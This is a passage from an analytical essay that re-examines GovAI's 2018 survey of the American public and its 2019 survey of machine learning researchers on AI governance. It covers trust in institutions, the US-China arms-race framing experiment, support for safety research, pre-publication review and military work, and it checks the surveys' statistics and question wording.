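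The lead depends partly on leaving the companies unnamed. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Apple scored between 33% and 38%, still above the government, while Facebook scored 21%, below it. A respondent asked about "tech companies" could have had any firm in mind, or the industry's products in general.

People generally had less confidence in an organisation to manage AI than to develop it. The gap was between two and six points for six of the seven organisations on both lists. Confidence in Facebook was slightly higher on the management question, but the difference was within the margin of error.

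Respondents rated their trust in the military and university researchers to develop AI, but not to manage it. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*, the web version of the report's summary, combines the two questions. It gives levels of trust in organisations to "develop and manage" AI and puts university researchers and the military first. According to a footnote in the report, the results for the two questions were similar. That was true for the institutions included in both, but it tells us little about the military. Someone could be happy for the armed forces to build AI for defence without wanting generals to write the rules for hospitals, employers and social media. Nor can we infer respondents' views of the military from the 27% for the federal government, because the civilian and military parts of the US government were 20 points apart on developing AI.

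### Views about AI or about institutions in general?

These answers resemble Americans' general confidence in the same institutions. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which a large majority had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the military and in scientists to act in the public's interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. In a 2018 Pew survey, fewer than a third of Americans thought that technology companies do what is right most of the time, and more than half thought these companies had too much power in the economy.

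Facebook's results also suggest that general reputation matters. In spring 2018 the company faced a scandal because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' personal data. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress in April, and the GovAI survey began less than two months later. But the scandal can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook had already come out well below the other organisations in a pilot survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Other polls found that people trusted Facebook less than its competitors with personal data.

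Most respondents had little information about how the FBI or NATO might develop AI, so they probably had not formed separate views on the subject. Confidence was slightly lower for managing AI than for developing it, which suggests that they paid some attention to the task. But only half had confidence in the military and university researchers to develop AI, far fewer than the overwhelming majorities in the Pew survey. AI in particular may have made people hesitate, or the gap may come from the surveys' different years, lists of institutions and answer options. A pollster could test these explanations by asking half of a sample about confidence in an institution to develop AI and the other half about confidence in it generally. Zhang and Dafoe's questionnaire did not include such a comparison.

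If the answers mostly reflect general confidence in the institutions, they are still useful to anyone choosing a regulator, because the public would probably have the same attitudes toward a real one. But the answers would then change with scandals and elections as well as with developments in AI.

In the conference paper, Zhang and Dafoe report an exploratory test of whether trust in these institutions predicts support for developing AI. They conclude that it doesn't, but the published results contain no estimate for trust itself. They give one coefficient each for corporate, international and US government institutions, compared with all others, and every coefficient lies between −0.03 and 0.02. Three types of institution, 19 demographic terms and every pairing of the two would account for all 79 terms in the model, leaving none for trust.

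If the three coefficients only record which type of institution a person was rating, they were bound to be close to zero, because the institutions were assigned at random and a random assignment can't predict anyone's opinion of AI. The coefficients may instead include the trust ratings but be labelled too briefly to show it. The published tables don't show which explanation is right, so the result should carry little weight until someone reruns the analysis on the public data.

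### How Americans saw China's AI

The questions about China began with an experiment in which half of the sample rated the United States in AI research and development compared with other industrialised countries, and the other half rated China. Of those asked about the United States, 46% said it was above average or the best in the world, and 53% of those asked about China said the same. Zhang and Dafoe say respondents underestimated both countries, which led the world on most measures. For example, American institutions accounted for 34% of the presenters at a major AI conference in 2017, and Chinese institutions for 23%.

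On a scale from 0 (below average) to 3 (best in the world), China's mean rating was 0.08 points higher than America's, a small but statistically significant difference. No respondent compared the two countries directly. About a quarter of respondents had no opinion, and some may have rated China highly because it did better than they expected.

The GovAI respondents were considering an arms race with a country that most Americans did not see as a critical threat. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *China Not Yet Seen as a Threat by the American Public*, a report on a 2018 survey, 39% of Americans called China's development as a world power a critical threat to vital US interests.

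### The arms-race experiment

Everyone in the second experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Each of the other three groups, of about 500 people, then read a different short text.

- The nationalist text reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the United States to invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
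- The war-risk text warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning in the same words, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and also that researchers could create it for the good of the world.

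Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies, which were shown in random order. One was for the United States to invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was for it to work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Averaged across the groups, 48% agreed with investing and 49% with cooperating.

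| Group | Agree with investing | Disagree | Agree with cooperating | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist text | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War-risk text | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common-humanity text | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation. It would have been close to −1 if everyone who favoured one policy had opposed the other. Zhang and Dafoe infer that many people did not think the policies excluded each other. They add that 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more investment, but with a correlation this close to zero, the share should have been about 48%, the same as in the whole sample. The 29% may refer to a single answer category, such as people who chose "somewhat agree" both times.

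Only the war-risk text had a statistically significant effect. According to the report, it reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", but the share who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%, so 27% can't be a change in percentage points. The web summary by the Center for the Governance of AI says that such information "slightly decreases" support.

The report's Appendix C has no table of this effect, but the published answers are enough to work out the unit. Respondents' answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Following the rule in *Appendix A*, "don't know" answers count as the overall average. The mean is then 0.614 in the control group and 0.446 among those who read the war-risk text:

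(0.614 − 0.446) / 0.614 ≈ 0.27

The 27% is therefore a relative fall in the average score, which changed by 0.17 points on a scale four points wide. "Slightly" describes the change better, because the percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. Numbering the same answers from 1 to 5 would have given averages of 3.614 and 3.446, a fall of about 5%.

Even the small effect is uncertain. A rough calculation gives a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.30 points. With three texts and two policies, there were six effects to test, and this one would probably fail the stricter threshold used for the 13 problems. The common-humanity text had no effect, which is strange because its warning about accidents was identical. Musk's mention of a world war may be what changed people's minds, Hawking's more hopeful remark may have offset the warning, or the difference could be due to chance.

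The questionnaire may also have hidden a larger effect, because the arms race was one of the 13 problems and its description gave the same warning about accidents in nearly the same words. If respondents answered in the printed order, 766 of the 2,000 had already read that warning, presumably including more than a third of the control group. For them, the experiment would have measured the effect of repeating the warning and adding a famous name.

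*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the web version of the report's chapter, presents these results under a heading claiming that communicating the dangers of an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". None of the three texts explained a trade-off between investing and cooperating, so the experiment didn't test this claim. The claim is a suggestion for later work, as is the researchers' proposal to try longer articles or videos.

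### Could the two countries cooperate?

Finally, each respondent judged how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on three problems from a list of five. Zhang and Dafoe report that the average was highest for making AI safe and aligned with human values, at 48%, and lowest for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, at 40%. In the published answers, the averages are about 45% for preventing cyber attacks, 43% for banning autonomous weapons and 40% for supporting people who lose their jobs to automation.

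About 1,200 people rated each problem, so the margins of error are under two points and the lead for safe and aligned AI is not due to chance. The authors find the low figure for surveillance unsurprising, given the two governments' different positions on human rights. The equally low figure for displaced workers is harder to interpret, because income support is usually a domestic matter and the question didn't explain what cooperation on it would involve.

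For all five problems, the most common answer was the middle one, a 40 to 60% chance, which many people may have chosen because they had no idea. The question also asked whether the countries "can" cooperate, so some respondents may have judged whether an agreement was possible, and others whether the two governments would make one.

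## Autumn 2019: which researchers answered, and whom they trusted

Fifteen months after the public survey, GovAI and its partners emailed 3,030 machine learning researchers a questionnaire about AI governance, the pace of progress in their field and the countries they might move to. The median respondent spent 17 minutes on it. As an incentive, the team offered a $250 gift card to one in ten respondents, chosen by lottery.

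### Who took part

Zhang and colleagues compiled their list from NeurIPS and ICML authors and people who had answered the 2016 survey. They warn that it may favour machine learning over other branches of AI, and theoretical over applied work. Doctoral students qualified if they had a paper, and they made up a third of the respondents.

The respondents worked or studied in 27 countries, according to *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), an article on the survey's questions about moving abroad. Of the 452 respondents whose country of residence was known, 209 lived in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom, and between 21 and 25 each in France, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and China. The results therefore mainly describe researchers in North America and Western Europe.

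The 524 respondents, 17% of those invited, include everyone who "completed at least some part" of the survey. Only 430 people rated any of the 13 problems and 434 rated any institutions, about 14% of those invited in each case. Each problem received ratings from 147 to 179 people, and most institutions from 99 to 134. Just 60 people rated the US military, 56 of whom did their research in the United States.

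The research team published inconsistent figures for the size of the sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which covers the questions about future AI, reports 524 responses from 2,652 authors at the 2018 conferences (20%) and, separately, 84 responses from 352 people recontacted from 2016 (24%). The article on governance reports the same 524 responses from all 3,030 people, including the recontacted group. The two counts cannot both be right, and 2,652 and 352 add up to 3,004, 26 short of 3,030.

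The forecasting paper also mentions a technical error that left some questions out of the survey for part of the sample. Those respondents completed a corrected version in March 2020, but the governance article dates the whole survey to September and October 2019. If the missing questions included some on governance, a few of the article's answers may have been collected five months later than it states, and the error could partly explain why about 90 of the 524 respondents rated no institutions.

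### The claim of a higher response rate

In the journal article, Zhang and colleagues state that their survey had more respondents, a higher response rate and more global coverage than the other surveys of AI researchers they reviewed. However, the 2016 survey whose sampling method they copied had a higher response rate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 of 1,634 authors answered that survey, or 21.5%. The 2019 rate was 17.3%, or 19.8% if the forecasting paper's count is correct. Only the recontacted group in 2019 responded at a higher rate than the 2016 sample, and everyone in that group had already agreed to one survey of this kind.

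The 2019 survey had more respondents than the 2016 survey, but its wider global coverage is doubtful because the 2016 respondents came from 43 countries, though the two teams may have counted countries differently. In the May 2021 preprint, Zhang and colleagues gave the 17% response rate in their methods section without comparing it to anything. They added the comparison in the journal version that August, and the forecasting paper repeats it.

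The response rate was a few percentage points lower in 2019 than in 2016, which makes little difference to the quality of the data. It may have fallen because the questionnaire was longer and the reward was less certain. The 2016 questionnaire took 12 minutes and respondents were offered payment for completing it, while the 2019 one took 17 minutes and respondents had a one-in-ten chance of a gift card. In both years, though, about four in five of the people invited did not answer.

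### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

To find out whether the respondents were unusual, the team collected public information about them and about a random sample of 446 non-respondents.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Enrolled in a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% |
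| Work in Europe | 33% | 28% |
| Work in Asia | 12% | 12% |
| Men | 91% | 89% |

The h-index combines how many papers a researcher has published with how often they are cited. Someone with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. Respondents were more junior on average than non-respondents, and more of them worked at universities. (Some people work in both academia and industry, so the shares for the two add up to more than 100%.) The differences in h-index, PhD enrolment and academic work are too large to be chance, but those in gender and region could be. When Zhang and colleagues analysed all the traits together, a low h-index and an academic job still predicted who answered. Being a doctoral student no longer did, probably because students have few citations and mostly work at universities.

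The survey team concluded that they "do not see evidence of concerning levels of response bias". This seems reasonable for the traits they measured, because academics and people in industry gave similar answers to most questions. For example, academics gave the United Nations a trust score of 1.77 and people in industry gave it 1.66, so reducing the share of academics by 12 percentage points would change the overall score by about 0.01. The two groups differed more about the US military, at 0.54 and 1.00, but the same adjustment would add only about 0.06 to its score.

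However, the comparison cannot show whether respondents and non-respondents held different opinions. Two professors with the same h-index, at the same university, may disagree about military AI. If the one who cares about ethics is more likely to spend 17 minutes on a questionnaire about it, the results will overstate concern about ethics even when the two groups match on the traits compared. The 2016 team tried to limit this problem by not mentioning the survey's subject in the invitation, but conceded in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that they could not rule out bias from traits they had not measured.

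Asking a sample of non-respondents two or three of the main questions, perhaps for a larger payment, would have given more direct evidence. Outsiders can't do much to improve on the published check, because Zhang and colleagues released only averages by country, region and type of workplace. This was a sensible precaution, since they had promised respondents privacy and researchers in such a small field could be identifiable from their individual answers. But without those answers, nobody else can reweight the results, as anyone can with the public survey.

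### Whom the researchers trusted

For the question on trust, respondents imagined that certain organisations "were in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and said how much they trusted each one to do so in the public's best interests. On the scale from 0 to 3, a score of 1 means "not too much trust" and 2 means "a fair amount".

The table compares their scores with those the article gives for the American public. The public answered separate questions about developing and managing AI, so the last column shows which question each public score comes from.

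| Institution | Researchers | US public | Public's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations such as AAAI | 2.12 | 1.35 | manage |
| Research organisations such as CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 | both |
| European Union | 1.98 | not asked | |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.35 | manage |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 | manage |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | not asked separately | |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 | both |
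| DeepMind | 1.37 | not asked | |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 | both |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.19 | both |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 | manage |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 | both |
| US military (US-based researchers) | 0.73 | 1.56 | develop |
| Tencent | 0.69 | not asked | |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 | both |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | not asked | |
| Baidu | 0.50 | not asked | |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | not asked | |
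| Chinese military (US-based researchers) | 0.30 | not asked | |

The researchers' scores have margins of error of between 0.1 and 0.2, so many adjacent entries in the table are effectively tied. OpenAI came first among the companies, but its lead over Microsoft, Google and DeepMind (an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company) could easily be due to chance. The European Union's lead over the United Nations is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.010).

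Only scientific associations and research organisations like CERN scored above 2. Zhang and colleagues remark that such neutral, scientific bodies played a relatively small part in developing and managing AI. That may have helped their scores, since they had had few chances to lose anyone's trust. The research organisation on the list was also hypothetical, an intergovernmental body for AI "similar to CERN", whereas Americans had rated existing organisations of that kind. Respondents were also judging their own profession when they rated AAAI.

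According to the article's abstract, the researchers have "moderate trust in most Western tech companies". Western companies other than Facebook scored between 0.88 and 1.50, around or above "not too much trust" and well short of "a fair amount". Respondents who worked in industry gave Google 1.25, Apple 0.87 and Amazon 0.63, all slightly lower than the scores from academics.

The comparison for technology companies as a whole is misleading. The article gives the researchers' score as 0.98 and the public's as 1.33. The public rated "tech companies" in general, but the researchers were not asked to do so, and their score is an average over ten named firms, three of them Chinese. For the five companies that both groups rated, the researchers' average is 1.06 and the public's is 1.13, so most of the apparent gap comes from the choice of companies.

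The public's scores for these companies have another problem. According to the article, the score for any institution that appeared in both of the public's questions is the average of the two answers. The article reports 0.78 for Facebook, but its detailed table gives 0.85 for developing AI and 0.91 for managing it, which average 0.88. All seven averaged scores are too low, by 0.04 to 0.10, and the article doesn't explain why. This hardly matters for most institutions, but the gap between researchers' score for Google and the public's lower one shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.08, which is within the margin of error.

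### Differences by country of first degree

Zhang and colleagues also divided the respondents by where each had taken their first degree, which Zhang's team could find online. This is a rough stand-in for nationality, and in the forecasting paper they cite an estimate that it misclassifies up to 20% of people.

Researchers with a first degree from the United States gave Western companies an average trust score of 1.16 and the three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, an average of 0.46. Those with a first degree from China trusted both groups of companies more, especially the Chinese ones, but they still gave Western companies a higher average (1.56) than Chinese companies (1.29).

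| Institution | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| Google | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Tencent | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| Alibaba | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| Baidu | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| US government | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Chinese government | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| US military | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Chinese military | 0.27 | 1.01 |

These scores are imprecise because each is based on answers from only 14 to 32 people. The two groups' scores for the Chinese government and Tencent each differ by more than a point, which is a large enough gap to be meaningful despite the imprecision. Their scores for the US government are nearly the same, and the difference for the US military could be due to chance.

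The Chinese-educated group generally gave higher scores, which explains part of the pattern. Averaged over all the institutions, people with a first degree from the United States or Europe gave scores about a third of a point lower. The Chinese-educated respondents also probably do not represent researchers in China. Judging by the number of ratings, there were about 65 of them, but only 21 of all respondents were known to live in China. Many must have emigrated, and people who choose to leave a country may think differently about its government from those who stay.

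Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave the European Union a score of 2.15, compared with 1.96 from those with a first degree from Europe and 1.68 from those with one from North America, so European loyalty does not seem to explain its high score. According to the article, "EU" was meant to cover universities and other institutions inside the Union as well as its government, but respondents saw only the name.

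### The gap over the military

The largest difference between the researchers and the public was over the US military. Americans gave it 1.56, level with university researchers at the top of their list, while the researchers who worked in the United States gave it 0.73. This second figure comes from only 56 people, but the gap is wide enough to survive the small sample. The standard error, which is about half the margin of error, is 0.10 for the researchers' score and 0.04 for the public's. For the difference between them it is:

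√(0.10² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.11

The gap of 0.83 points is more than seven times that size, and its 95% range runs from about 0.62 to 1.04.

Non-response could explain the gap between the researchers' and the public's trust in the military only if the researchers who did not answer held very different views from those who did. If 17% of the invited researchers in the United States answered, the rest would need to average about 1.73 for the whole group to match the public's 1.56. That is a full point higher than the average among those who answered. A difference that large is hard to believe, especially since even respondents working in industry gave the military only 1.00.

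Researchers working outside the United States also distrusted the military. They gave the armed forces of the country where they did research an average trust rating of 0.83, and its government 1.33.

Question wording could account for part of the gap. Americans rated their confidence in the military to develop AI in the public interest, while the researchers had to imagine the military with the power to "strongly shape" the development and use of advanced AI. Someone could trust the military to build a good navigation system and still not want it to have that much influence over everyone else's AI.

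The public survey gives some idea of how much such a change can matter. For the institutions that appeared in both of its questions, the scores for developing and managing AI differed by at most 0.16 points, about a fifth of the gap over the military. The researchers' question differed from both public questions more than those two differed from each other, so the effect could be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to account for the whole gap.

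It is harder to tell whether the gap is specific to AI researchers. They were about 91% male, highly educated and mostly young, with an average graduation year of 2009. Many had also grown up outside the United States. The article compares them with all American adults without adjusting for age, education or nationality. If young American graduates in other fields also distrust the military, the difference has little to do with working on AI. Comparing the researchers with the younger graduates among the 2,000 public respondents would have helped settle this, although few of those graduates would have rated the military.

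Comparing the groups' views of the United Nations is a little safer, because Americans had judged its ability to manage AI, which is closer to shaping the technology than developing it is. Researchers rated the United Nations 0.68 points higher than the public did, a difference about eight times its standard error. Respondents in other countries don't account for the difference, because researchers in the United States gave the United Nations 1.77 and those with an American first degree gave it 1.73. Education and age could still explain it.

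### Ratings of the 13 problems

The researchers also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage the same 13 problems carefully over the next ten years, on the same scale as the public.

| Problem | Researchers | US public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice bias | 2.59 | 2.53 | +0.06 |
| Self-driving cars | 2.58 | 2.56 | +0.02 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.57 | 2.47 | +0.10 |
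| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 | −0.07 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 | −0.03 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 | −0.11 |
| Digital manipulation | 2.47 | 2.53 | −0.06 |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 | −0.07 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 | −0.19 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 | −0.20 |
| Jobs lost to automation | 2.27 | 2.50 | −0.23 |
| Hiring bias | 2.18 | 2.54 | −0.36 |
| US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 | −0.75 |

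Only the last five differences are clearly larger than chance would produce, and in all five the researchers gave the lower rating. Zhang and colleagues point out that data privacy, surveillance and self-driving cars are among the top five problems in both groups. This overlap means little, because the researchers' first eight scores lie within 0.14 points of each other, and each has a margin of error of about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also say that researchers placed "slightly more importance" than the public on critical failures, criminal justice bias and self-driving cars, but those differences could all be due to chance.

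Gender may explain some of the lower ratings. Among the researchers, 91% of respondents were men, and men rated the problems 0.28 points lower than women and people of other genders. If half of the respondents had been women, the average would have been about 0.12 points higher, assuming the same gender gap. This would remove more than half of the difference for cyber attacks and value alignment, but only a third for hiring bias and a sixth for competition with China. The estimate is rough because it relies on a few dozen women.

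The researchers gave US-China competition the lowest rating on their list, 0.4 points below the next lowest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wording could be responsible. Researchers may have believed that the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce them by careful management. The researchers also saw only the words "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI", whereas Americans had read a paragraph about an arms race that might end in catastrophic accidents. Someone who took "competition" to mean little more than rival companies selling similar products would see less to manage.

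Nationality doesn't seem to explain the low rating. Researchers with an American first degree rated the problem 1.90, far below the American public's rating, and those with a European first degree rated it 1.59. Those with a Chinese first degree rated it 2.26, but there were only 17 of them, and the difference between them and the American-degree group is not statistically significant.

Opinions about surveillance differed more clearly by background. Researchers with a first degree from Europe rated it 2.81, the highest of their 13 ratings, while those with a first degree from China rated it 2.10, their lowest. The overall score of 2.53 averages out this disagreement, and would have been different if more people educated in China had taken part.

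The wording of other items had also changed since the public survey. The item on autonomous weapons had asked Americans about a ban, but it asked researchers about treaties to prevent "misuse", which a person could support while accepting other uses. For people who lose their jobs to automation, the researchers' item proposed to "guarantee a good standard of living". That sounds more like a commitment to a policy than a problem to manage, which may have lowered support for the item.

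The item on critical failures changed the most. The public's version mentioned fears of an accident that could kill at least 10% of humanity. The researchers' version gave two examples, a regional power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash caused by automated algorithms. The researchers ranked the problem third, and the public ranked it last. The researchers were rating much smaller accidents, which they may have considered more likely, so the scores do not show which group was more worried about the same event.

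## Autumn 2019: safety research, publication and military work

When researchers rated the 13 problems, they judged what companies and governments should do. They also answered questions about how much research should go into safety, how much of their research they should publish, and whether they should do research for the military.

### More priority for safety

Respondents first read a definition of AI safety research that covered work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operator intends. The examples were algorithms that people can interpret, systems that cope with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and systems whose behaviour matches the operator's true intentions.

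The machine learning researchers then said how much priority the tech industry, academia and governments should give AI safety research, compared with the present. Of 284 people, 84 answered "much more", 109 "more" and 68 "about the same". Fifteen wanted less, and eight didn't know. Zhang and colleagues combine the first two groups when they report that 68% of researchers (193 of 284) wanted AI safety to have more priority. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

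The article does not explain why only 284 people answered on safety, when 373 answered the questions on publication and about 438 answered those on military work. People giving up partway can't be the whole explanation. If everyone had seen the questions in the same order, the smaller group would fall entirely inside the larger one. But only 257 people answered on both safety and publication, while 27 answered on safety but not publication, and 116 answered on publication but not safety.

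The team may have shown the safety questions to a random part of the sample, as it did with many other items, or the technical error that left some questions out of some questionnaires may have removed them. Either explanation fits the fact that almost nobody in the group of 284 skipped a safety question. If the 284 were selected at random, they can represent all 524 respondents. If not, the results are subject to a second selection effect in addition to the one from the 17% response rate.

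### What non-respondents could change

To see how much the researchers who ignored the survey could matter, suppose that the 284 do stand for all respondents, and let x be the share of non-respondents who wanted more safety research. Exactly half of all the invited researchers would hold that view if:

0.17 × 0.68 + 0.83 × x = 0.50

This gives x ≈ 0.46, so if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents wanted more safety research, only a minority of the people invited wanted it, even though 68% of those who answered did. The 284 make up only 9% of those invited, so if they were a self-selected group, the threshold rises to 48%.

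A gap of 22 points between respondents and non-respondents would be large, but it is possible in a survey about ethics and governance. One result is mild evidence against it. If interest in safety had both drawn people to the survey and produced the 68%, respondents who knew the subject well should have been much more supportive than the rest. But each step up a five-point scale of familiarity went with only 0.1 points more support on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more), and the link was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

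Only 3% of respondents said they were not familiar with the field at all, and 15% chose the top of the scale, for which the questionnaire gave the example of having worked on the topic. The definition was so broad that this 15% could include people who study misleading inputs for purely technical reasons.

### The rise from 49%

In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, 49% wanted safety to have higher priority. Zhang and colleagues call the increase to 68% "significant growth", but add that the different definitions may have caused it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a difference of 19 points would exceed the margin of error even if only 50 people had answered in 2016.

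The 2016 definition was narrower. It covered research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI, and excluded anything that progress in capabilities would achieve anyway. Its examples included long-term risks to human existence, policy research, and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified). The 2019 definition mentioned none of these. The only example in both was making algorithms interpretable.

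Making image recognition work in bad weather makes a system more robust, so it counts as safety research under the 2019 definition. It probably would not count under the 2016 definition, because its main aim is a more capable system. Respondents who considered talk of human extinction a distraction also had a reason to answer "less" in 2016 that was absent from the 2019 questionnaire. Both changes would tend to raise the 2019 figure, though by an unknown amount.

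The comparison with "today", on the other hand, could hide a rise in support for safety research. If the field had expanded its safety research between 2016 and 2019, a person who wanted the same total amount in both years would have been less likely to ask for more in 2019. The same percentage asking for more in both years would then have meant that respondents wanted a larger total in 2019.

Zhang and colleagues could have separated changes in opinion from the effect of the new wording by giving half of the 2019 sample the old definition of safety research. They took a similar precaution in the forecasting part of the survey, where they showed the researchers recontacted from 2016 the same definition of advanced AI as before. They report no such comparison for safety.

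Under the new wording, the 68% who wanted more safety research weren't necessarily asking for protection against misuse, because an operator can deliberately harm other people with a system that does exactly what the operator intends. Respondents also didn't have to say what the field should do less of.

### An hour's discussion before publishing

The question on publication did mention cost. It asked whether research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review, "taking into account the cost", for example in researchers' time. The questionnaire defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethical implications of publication whenever work has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to meet three conditions:

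- The lead and senior authors take part.
- It lasts at least an hour.
- It can lead to real decisions, such as not publishing parts of the research.

Of the 373 people who answered, 20% strongly agreed, 39% somewhat agreed, 19% somewhat disagreed and 14% strongly disagreed, and 6% didn't know. The article reports total support of 59%, the sum of the rounded figures, but the counts (223 of 373) come to 59.8%, with a margin of error of 5 points.

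In the abstract of the journal article, Zhang and colleagues wrote that "a strong majority" supported both more safety research and pre-publication review. In their 2022 summary, they kept "strong majority" for safety research but claimed only "a majority" for review. The later wording is better because a third of respondents disagreed with review and the majority is more vulnerable to non-response. Support among all invited researchers would fall below half if fewer than 48% of non-respondents agreed, which is only 12 points below the share of respondents who did.

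The proposal was also fairly mild. It required no outside reviewer and gave nobody a veto, so a research group could meet for an hour, decide that the risk was acceptable and publish everything. The definition doesn't specify who decides whether work has "some chance" of doing harm. People could have agreed with the proposal whether they wanted an independent ethics board or a frank talk among co-authors.

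### What researchers thought they must share

The survey took place during a dispute about this kind of decision. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that generates text). The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version until November, citing concerns about malicious use. Most respondents answered in September and October, before the full release.

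Each respondent rated how important it is to share three of seven parts of a research project, on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant that the field should encourage researchers to share the part, and a 4 meant that researchers need a very strong reason not to share it.

| Part of the research | Mean (0 to 5) | "Must be shared every time" |
|---|---|---|
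| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 84% |
| Results | 4.63 | 74% |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 66% |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | not published |
| Code | 3.74 | 27% |
| Training data | 3.54 | 16% |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 22% |

The article gives the trained model's 22% as the low end of the range. Its detailed chart shows a lower figure, 16%, for training data, although the trained model has the lowest mean. Each part received between 143 and 174 answers, so chance could produce either difference.

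Besides the 22%, another 31% said that researchers need a very strong reason not to share a trained model, so about half put the burden of proof on whoever withholds one. OpenAI had given a reason, but the survey didn't cover whether respondents found it strong enough. Many respondents may also have had reasons for withholding models that were unrelated to misuse, since training data can be private or belong to someone else, and a company may not want to give away a model that was expensive to build.

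Together, the two sets of answers fit a compromise close to what OpenAI did. Since about 60% supported review and 84% thought that a high-level description must always be public, at least four in ten respondents held both views. They would accept a review that led researchers to withhold a model or some data, but not one that stopped them from describing the basic idea. Such a review would help little if the idea itself were dangerous.

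People who wanted more safety research, and people who knew more about it, were more likely to support pre-publication review. Neither factor predicted how openly they thought researchers should share their work in general. This suggests that supporters of review wanted closer scrutiny of risky projects and had no broader preference for secrecy.

Views on trained models varied by where people took their first degree. The mean was 4.04 among those who took it in Asia and 3.16 among those who took it in North America, a difference of nearly four standard errors. The gap between academics (3.54) and people in industry (3.05) was about two standard errors, which is weak evidence when there are seven parts to compare.

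In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to submit a statement of their work's possible impact, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers reviewed them. This differs from the practice in the survey question, because a conference sees a paper after its authors have decided to publish it and, in machine learning, often after they have put it online.

### Three kinds of military work

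On military work, respondents said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country developing each of two technologies for that country's government. The two were chosen at random from three. One was lethal autonomous weapons, described in the questionnaire as able to target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. The others were surveillance technology to help intelligence agencies analyse images, video, sound and text, and software to improve military logistics, such as storing and transporting weapons and food.

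| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Number asked | 306 | 289 | 281 |

Almost three-quarters of the researchers opposed work on autonomous weapons, but supporters of logistics work outnumbered opponents by three to one. So the researchers' low trust in armed forces did not lead most of them to oppose all military work. Few respondents seem to have considered logistics software morally similar to the weapons it helps deliver to the front.

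The percentages combine attitudes to the governments of many countries, so they do not measure opposition to the US Department of Defense alone. The published breakdowns are by place of first degree and type of workplace. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), autonomous weapons scored −1.46 among people with a first degree from Europe, −1.24 among those with one from the United States and −0.89 among the 41 with one from China. The scores among academics and people in industry were nearly the same, at −1.31 and −1.29.

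### What opponents said they would do

Respondents who opposed work on a technology then selected any actions they would take if their own organisation decided to develop it. The table gives the results as shares of everyone asked about each technology, assuming that people who did not oppose the work would take no action against it.

| Action | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
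| Avoid working on the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Express concern to a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 29% | 13% | 3% |
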